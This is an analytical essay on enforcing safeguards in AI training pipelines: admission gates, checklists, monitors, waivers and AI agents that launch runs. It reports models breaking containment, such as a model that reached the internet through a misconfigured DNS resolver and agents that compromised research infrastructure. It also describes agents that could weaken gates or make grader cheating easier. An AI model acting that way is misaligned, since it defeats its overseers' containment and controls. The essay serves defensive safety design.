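A gate can enforce only what its designers can express as a rule. It can confirm that a run uses the filtered copy of a dataset, but not that the filter removed the right documents. It can require the name of a person on call, but can't ensure that the person understands the alerts. If the company adds required fields about these matters, people may fill them in without thinking, as the nurses in Copenhagen ticked their boxes, and the gate will accept the answers.

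Some requirements also change with the purpose of the experiment. A researcher studying how models learn to hide their reasoning may need to deliberately expose that reasoning to a grader. A fixed rule against doing so would block the work, so someone has to decide whether its scientific value justifies an exception.

### Runs that don't pass through the gate

Old systems are a common reason for incomplete coverage. Google exempts some older web components from its rules against cross-site scripting until developers rewrite them, and some of the remaining bugs come from those components. AI companies also have systems that the gate may not cover, such as partner environments, newly acquired clusters and experiments that began before it existed.

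Let c be the share of runs that pass through the gate, g the rate at which the gate fails, and p the rate at which researchers omit the safeguard on the other runs. The share of unprotected runs is then (1 − c)p + cg. If the gate never fails and covers 98% of 5,000 runs, but researchers omit the safeguard on 10% of the remaining 100, ten runs go unprotected. If researchers instead applied the safeguard by hand across all 5,000 runs, with an omission rate of 0.1%, only five would go unprotected. The ten could also be riskier than average, because researchers may have moved their most unusual experiments outside the gate after having trouble getting them through it.

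Removing the last few exceptions can therefore help more than further improving the admission controller. Anthropic's retirement of old configurations does this. OpenAI went further in August by keeping workloads paused until they met the new standard, which gave each team a strong reason to comply but also stopped useful work for weeks.

### Administrators and exceptions

Whoever maintains the gate can usually change it. Google reduces this risk by requiring review for policy changes and tightly controlling the systems that enforce the policies. Kern describes another precaution, in which engineers reach sensitive systems only through a trusted program that can check each command, record it and require a second person's approval. This makes a well-meaning engineer less likely to open the network for every run by typing the wrong command.

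Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that people keep even when they don't need them. The same limits should apply to automated accounts, particularly now that AI agents do much of the companies' engineering. If an agent that writes infrastructure code could also approve changes to the gate, a model might weaken the controls on its successors. Anthropic runs an automated review of infrastructure changes before they take effect, but a reviewer based on a similar model could miss the same problems as the agent.

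Waivers need an expiry date. Suppose a company grants 20 a month. If they never expire, 240 are in force after a year, and a researcher can copy any of them into a new configuration. With a 30-day expiry, only about 20 are in force at a time. Whoever reviews a renewal should compare it with the original rule instead of last month's waiver, which NASA's reviewers failed to do with the shuttle's O-rings.

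Google's emergency override at least leaves a record. A company could publish each team's number of overrides internally every month. A rising number might mean that people are becoming careless, or that the gate is rejecting too many legitimate jobs. Reading a sample of the written justifications should show which is more likely.

### Faults in the gate

A shared gate can fail on many runs at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a fault disables it for a month. With 5,000 runs spread evenly over the year, the fault would leave about 417 runs unprotected, or an expected 4.2 a year. That is close to the five omissions expected from people who skip a step 0.1% of the time. But the gate's omissions would all fall in the 1% of years when it fails, whereas people would skip the step at least once in more than 99% of years. The gate is therefore much better for a hazard like an open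 internet connection, where one omission may do serious harm.

This comparison assumes that somebody finds the fault within a month, but Anthropic's larger chain-of-thought error lasted long enough to show that this may not happen. People also tend to stop checking what they believe a system already enforces, so a gate can stop a colleague from looking who might otherwise have noticed the problem.

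OpenAI's network controls had a fault of this kind in September 2026. The company had rebuilt much of its research infrastructure that summer and designed the new controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. A model then got through because of a misconfigured DNS resolver, part of the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that even several layers of isolation can't guarantee containment of more capable models, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). It now has its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the real internet, break out of their sandboxes and contact other isolated agents, so that staff can repair any weaknesses these tests expose.

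Kern points out that a design like Google's confines the remaining risk to a few shared components, which experts can examine far more closely than thousands of separate programs. The same should be true of a training gate. After every update, engineers can submit jobs that break each rule and confirm that the cluster rejects them. They can also switch off the admission controller during a planned test to see whether the gate fails closed. Gulfstream never ran this kind of functional test on the G-IV's throttle interlock.

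## Comparing the three methods on one training pipeline

No AI company has published how often people omit the same safeguard under a checklist, an automated check and a gate, so this section compares the three methods at a hypothetical company whose numbers are all assumed. The company launches 5,000 training runs a quarter, or about 55 a day. It wants to hide the chain of thought from its graders, block network access, filter out hazardous data, test checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, and monitor every run with someone on call.

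### Choosing a method for each safeguard

The choice depends mostly on whether software can verify the safeguard, whether the company can undo the effects of a lapse, how much harm it does to block a sound run by mistake, and who could bypass the block.

| Safeguard | Can software verify it? | Can the company undo a lapse? | Cost of a wrongful block | Who could bypass it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
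| Closed network | Mostly, by trying to get out from inside the run | Not if the model has reached outside systems | About a day's delay | Administrators, and anyone with machines outside the cluster | Gate, plus a separate check during the run |
| Chain of thought hidden from graders | Mostly | Only until later models train on the affected model's text | A new environment has to wait | Environment builders | Shared code that removes it, plus a test of each changed environment |
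| Hazardous data filtered | It can verify which copy the run uses, but not whether the filter worked | Yes, by retraining from an earlier checkpoint | A new data source has to wait | Whoever can register a dataset | Gate on the dataset's version, plus a written review of each new source |
| Capability tests | It can verify that the test ran, but not what the result means | Usually, by testing the next checkpoint | Thousands of idle chips | The leader of the run, who sets the schedule | Automatic tests, plus a gate before staff or customers get the model |
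| Monitor with a person on call | Yes, by sending test alerts | Not if a serious incident went unnoticed | About a day's delay | The person on call, by acknowledging alerts without acting | Gate, plus an automatic pause |

The gate for capability tests belongs after training. Pausing a large run for every test would waste a lot of compute, and a few more hours of training rarely do harm. The company can let the run continue during the test but keep the checkpoint from other staff until somebody has read the result. But if the model may already be close to a dangerous threshold, the company should pause the run for the test.

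The monitor needs two deadlines. If nobody acknowledges an alert within a few minutes, the run pauses. If somebody acknowledges it, the run should still pause half an hour later unless that person has recorded a reason to continue. The second deadline covers cases like OpenAI's September run, where somebody had acknowledged the alert.

Dividing the work this way leaves people with far fewer questions to answer. For 5,000 runs a quarter, a five-item checklist means 25,000 confirmations, which would take 417 hours at five minutes per checklist. Suppose people instead review 60 new or changed environments, 20 new data sources and 100 capability results. Even if two people each spend an hour on every one of these 180 decisions, the total is 360 hours.

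### How the failures compare

Suppose the company uses only one of the three methods to keep the network closed. With a checklist, people omit the safeguard on 1% of runs. An automated check catches 95% of those omissions, and somebody fixes every run it flags. A gate stops all omissions, but each quarter it has a 1% chance of developing a fault that lets 2,000 runs start unprotected.

| Arrangement | Average unprotected runs per quarter | Chance of at least one in a quarter | A bad quarter |
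|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 50 | over 99.9% | About 65 runs |
| Checklist and automated check | 2.5 | 92% | About 6 runs |
| Gate | 20 | 1% | 2,000 runs |

The gate averages eight times as many unprotected runs as the automated check, but it has none in 99 quarters out of 100, so it is a much better choice for the network. The average matters more for the chain of thought, where harm builds up with exposure, so on these figures a company that could use only one method should choose the automated check for that safeguard.

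The assumptions are optimistic for both the automated check and the gate, though. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real flags, 12 runs go unprotected each quarter instead of 2.5. The result for the gate is based on every run passing through it.

### When one fault disables many runs

The gate's bad quarter is a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects every run that depends on the gate. No single run looks unusual, whereas if fifty engineers each forget a setting, a colleague may notice some of their separate mistakes.

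A second layer helps if the same fault doesn't disable it. Suppose the company keeps its automated check running behind the gate. If the check has an independent 95% chance of catching each unprotected run, the chance that it misses all of the first three is one in 8,000. Staff would learn of the fault almost at once and could stop all launches.

But the gate and the check could fail together if both read the network setting from the same field in the job's specification and an update changed what that field means. Both would then pass every run. If one gate fault in ten also disables the check, about two runs a quarter would still be unprotected on average, however good the check is the rest of the time. Raising its detection rate from 95% to 99% would hardly help. The check would avoid this shared weakness if it tried to reach an outside address instead of reading the field.

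Anthropic had a failure of this type in a different safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes classifiers meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people hired through outside vendors had access to the models. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so staff had no record of flagged conversations that might have alerted them to the problem.

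These were conversations with contractors, not training runs, but a flag in a training cluster could disable a gate and its logs in the same way. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. The known damage therefore looks limited, but Anthropic learned this only afterwards.

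### Testing the gate with dummy jobs

A company can find such faults by regularly submitting dummy jobs that the gate should reject. One specifies an open network, another uses an unfiltered dataset, a third has nobody on call, and a fourth relies on an expired waiver. Each should break a single rule and otherwise copy a recent real job. If a dummy job breaks two rules, the gate may reject it for one even though the check for the other has stopped working.

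The dummy jobs should be harmless if the gate lets them in. They can load random weights instead of a real model and contact no outside address except a server the company owns. The company also needs a dummy job that follows every rule, since a gate that rejected everything would pass all the other tests.

In the hypothetical company, 2,000 unprotected runs correspond to a fault that lasts about 36 days. Tests shorten that time. If a fault begins at a random moment and the next test always reveals it, it lasts on average for half the interval between tests:

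| Interval between tests | Unprotected runs per fault, on average | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 2,000 | 20 |
| 30 days | about 820 | 8.2 |
| 7 days | about 190 | 1.9 |
| 1 day | about 27 | 0.27 |
| 1 hour | about 1 | 0.01 |

Daily tests reduce the average almost as much as a gate that breaks 75 times less often, and are probably far easier to achieve. They don't change the 1% chance of a fault, so at least a few runs may still start unprotected before the next test.

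The company has to test every route by which a job can start, including old clusters and partners' environments, and it should also test what happens after launch. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A dummy job that contacts an external server owned by the company would test both the detection and the shutdown, and staff could time how long the job keeps running after first contact. In September 2026 the shutdown failed even though the alert worked, and a test of the alert alone would have missed that failure.

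Dummy jobs test only for violations that someone anticipated. A person or another model has to attack the sandbox from inside to find a weakness like OpenAI's misconfigured DNS resolver.

### Whether small experiments need the same safeguards

Companies also have to decide whether an afternoon's experiment needs the same safety procedures as a month-long run. People who want the same rules everywhere can point out that danger depends more on the model than on the length of the run. A short experiment with the company's most capable model could end in an attack on an outside server, which a weak model could not carry out even in a much longer run. Also, if a researcher's new environment improves results in a small experiment, it may be part of a released model's training within weeks, along with any flaws in its grader.

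Sorting runs into classes creates another way to fail, because a run can be put in the wrong class. Suppose the hypothetical company puts 4,000 of its 5,000 runs in a class with lighter safeguards, and 1% of those belong in the stricter class. Then 40 risky runs a quarter would go without full protection, nearly as many as the checklist missed, and the company's records would list all 40 as compliant.

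The case for lighter rules is that safeguards take time and compute, and some achieve nothing on a small model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, starts with preliminary tests that need few resources and reserves further measures for more capable models. It is a policy for a whole company, but the same reasoning applies to a tiny model that couldn't write a working exploit. Engineers who have to wait for a pointless test every afternoon will look for ways around the useful ones too.

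Delaying small runs can also delay safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It acknowledged that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how much security restrictions can disrupt training. After discovering on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that runs code in containers during training, then restored it with tight restrictions. RL compute fell sharply while teams reworked their experiments, although part of the fall came from OpenAI's deliberate two-week pause.

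The rules that followed on August 7 applied only to the Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers probably moved some of their work to models the new rules didn't cover.

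Both sides can cite this result. The rules reduced risk and left few chips idle if the other models were less dangerous, but they pushed work to places with less protection if some of those models were nearly as capable as Astra. The figures don't measure how much research OpenAI lost, because a chip running a researcher's second-best experiment counts the same as one running the best.

A model's class can change while people are working with it, as Astra's did. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, which includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Any experiment with Astra in the preceding weeks had run under rules for a less dangerous model. A company can reduce this risk by assuming a new model belongs in the strictest class until tests show otherwise, but that would slow the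 early experiments that researchers most want to run.

The dispute is easier to resolve if the company decides the scope of each safeguard separately. A closed network, a filtered dataset and shared code that removes the chain of thought add little overhead per run once built, so they should apply to every run. Exemptions would save little, and someone would have to classify the runs. Capability tests should depend on the model, since testing a tiny one every few hours wastes compute.

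Monitoring is the hardest case because it adds roughly 20% to the cost of the output it covers. If the 4,000 small runs generate only a tenth of the company's model output, exempting them lowers the overhead from 20% to 18% of the cost of all output, which is too small a saving to justify leaving four-fifths of the runs unmonitored. If small runs generate half of the output, the saving is 10 percentage points, and the company might reasonably exempt weak models that have no tools.

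Whatever the rules, software should determine each run's class from the model's weights, the tools and the type of task, and use the strictest class if any of these is missing. A researcher who wants to start by evening shouldn't have to decide whether their own run is risky. OpenAI's rules use similar criteria, requiring the strictest security for Astra, models built for cyber work, and all other cyber-related work regardless of the model.

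### Waivers that expire

Some runs need an exception, such as an experiment that deliberately shows a grader the chain of thought. Suppose managers at the hypothetical company grant 20 waivers a month and researchers use each for five runs. That makes 300 waived runs a quarter, six times as many as the checklist missed. A company that reported only gate failures could truthfully report none, so it should report the total number of unprotected runs for each safeguard, including waived runs.

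The gate can enforce a waiver's limits. The waiver specifies one safeguard, one model, a maximum number of runs, an end date and the protection that replaces the missing safeguard. The gate counts each run and rejects further jobs once the waiver reaches its run limit or end date, so nobody has to remember to end it.

A quarterly limit on waived runs would also make managers compare requests. If the limit is 100, a team that wants 60 has to explain why its experiment should get most of them. Managers can still raise the limit, but only openly. Repeated renewals usually mean the normal system lacks something people need, such as an internal copy of common software.

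The flag that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers worked like a waiver with no end date. If it had expired every 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about ten times, and might have asked why a setting for internal use covered 50,000 contractors.

An approved exception can still end badly. Anthropic mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there. A waiver for an open network should therefore require a substitute safeguard, such as a short list of permitted addresses or a person who watches the run and can stop it.

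### When AI agents launch the runs

AI agents now do much of the work around training experiments. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. The number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, although its compute had also grown. Agents were spending more of their effort on monitoring runs.

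People were still closely involved. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Running time is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did, and OpenAI doesn't report the share of its runs that agents launch without a person's approval.

Agents remove some causes of skipped steps. They don't get tired or impatient, so they can test the sandbox before every launch. A checklist that would exhaust an engineer over 5,000 runs takes an agent a few seconds per run.

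But when agents follow the same instructions, mistakes that would otherwise be scattered can become common-cause failures, where one error affects many runs at once. Suppose the hypothetical company's agents launch all 5,000 runs from ten templates, 500 runs each, and each template has a 1% chance of lacking a safeguard. The average is still 50 unprotected runs a quarter, but about 90% of quarters would have none and the rest would have at least 500. Reviewing ten templates carefully is much easier than reviewing 5,000 runs, so the company gains from this arrangement if somebody reviews the templates.

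More runs also mean more work for the people who review flags. If agents triple the number of runs to 15,000, the detector that raised 295 flags in the earlier example would raise about 885. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewers would need 221 hours instead of 74. The company may be tempted to have agents review the flags as well.

Agents that review other agents' work may miss the same problems, and Redwood Research warns that some AI systems might try to undermine safety work. The company running the pipeline can measure how much its agents overlook by giving them templates with a safeguard missing and counting how often they notice the omission.

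Anthropic accidentally ran a small test of this kind after its first AI search for unauthorised access missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later, much wider scan found all four known incidents again. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a scan that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Fifty planted cases would give a much better estimate of the miss rate.

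OpenAI's guidelines for training runs include using agents to find and repair faulty RL environments, according to 卜. This could clear a backlog that people can't, but an agent that repairs a grader can also break it or make cheating easier for the next model. Any repair should therefore cancel the environment's certificate until somebody retests it, and the gate can enforce this.

Agents can also be more persistent than researchers. When a gate rejects a job, a researcher might change the specification and try five times before asking for help. An agent told to get the experiment running could try 500 versions overnight. If each version has a one in 1,000 chance of slipping through a gap in the rules, the researcher gets an unsafe job through 0.5% of the time and the agent 39% of the time, even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rules. The company should limit resubmissions and send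 repeated rejections to a person. It should also prevent agents from granting waivers, choosing a run's class or changing the gate.

Agents may also give colleagues fewer chances to notice something odd. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI is probably right to treat this as a sign that agents are good at solving technical problems. But an agent asked only to fix a crash may not ask why the run's network is open, as a person from another team looking at the same run might.
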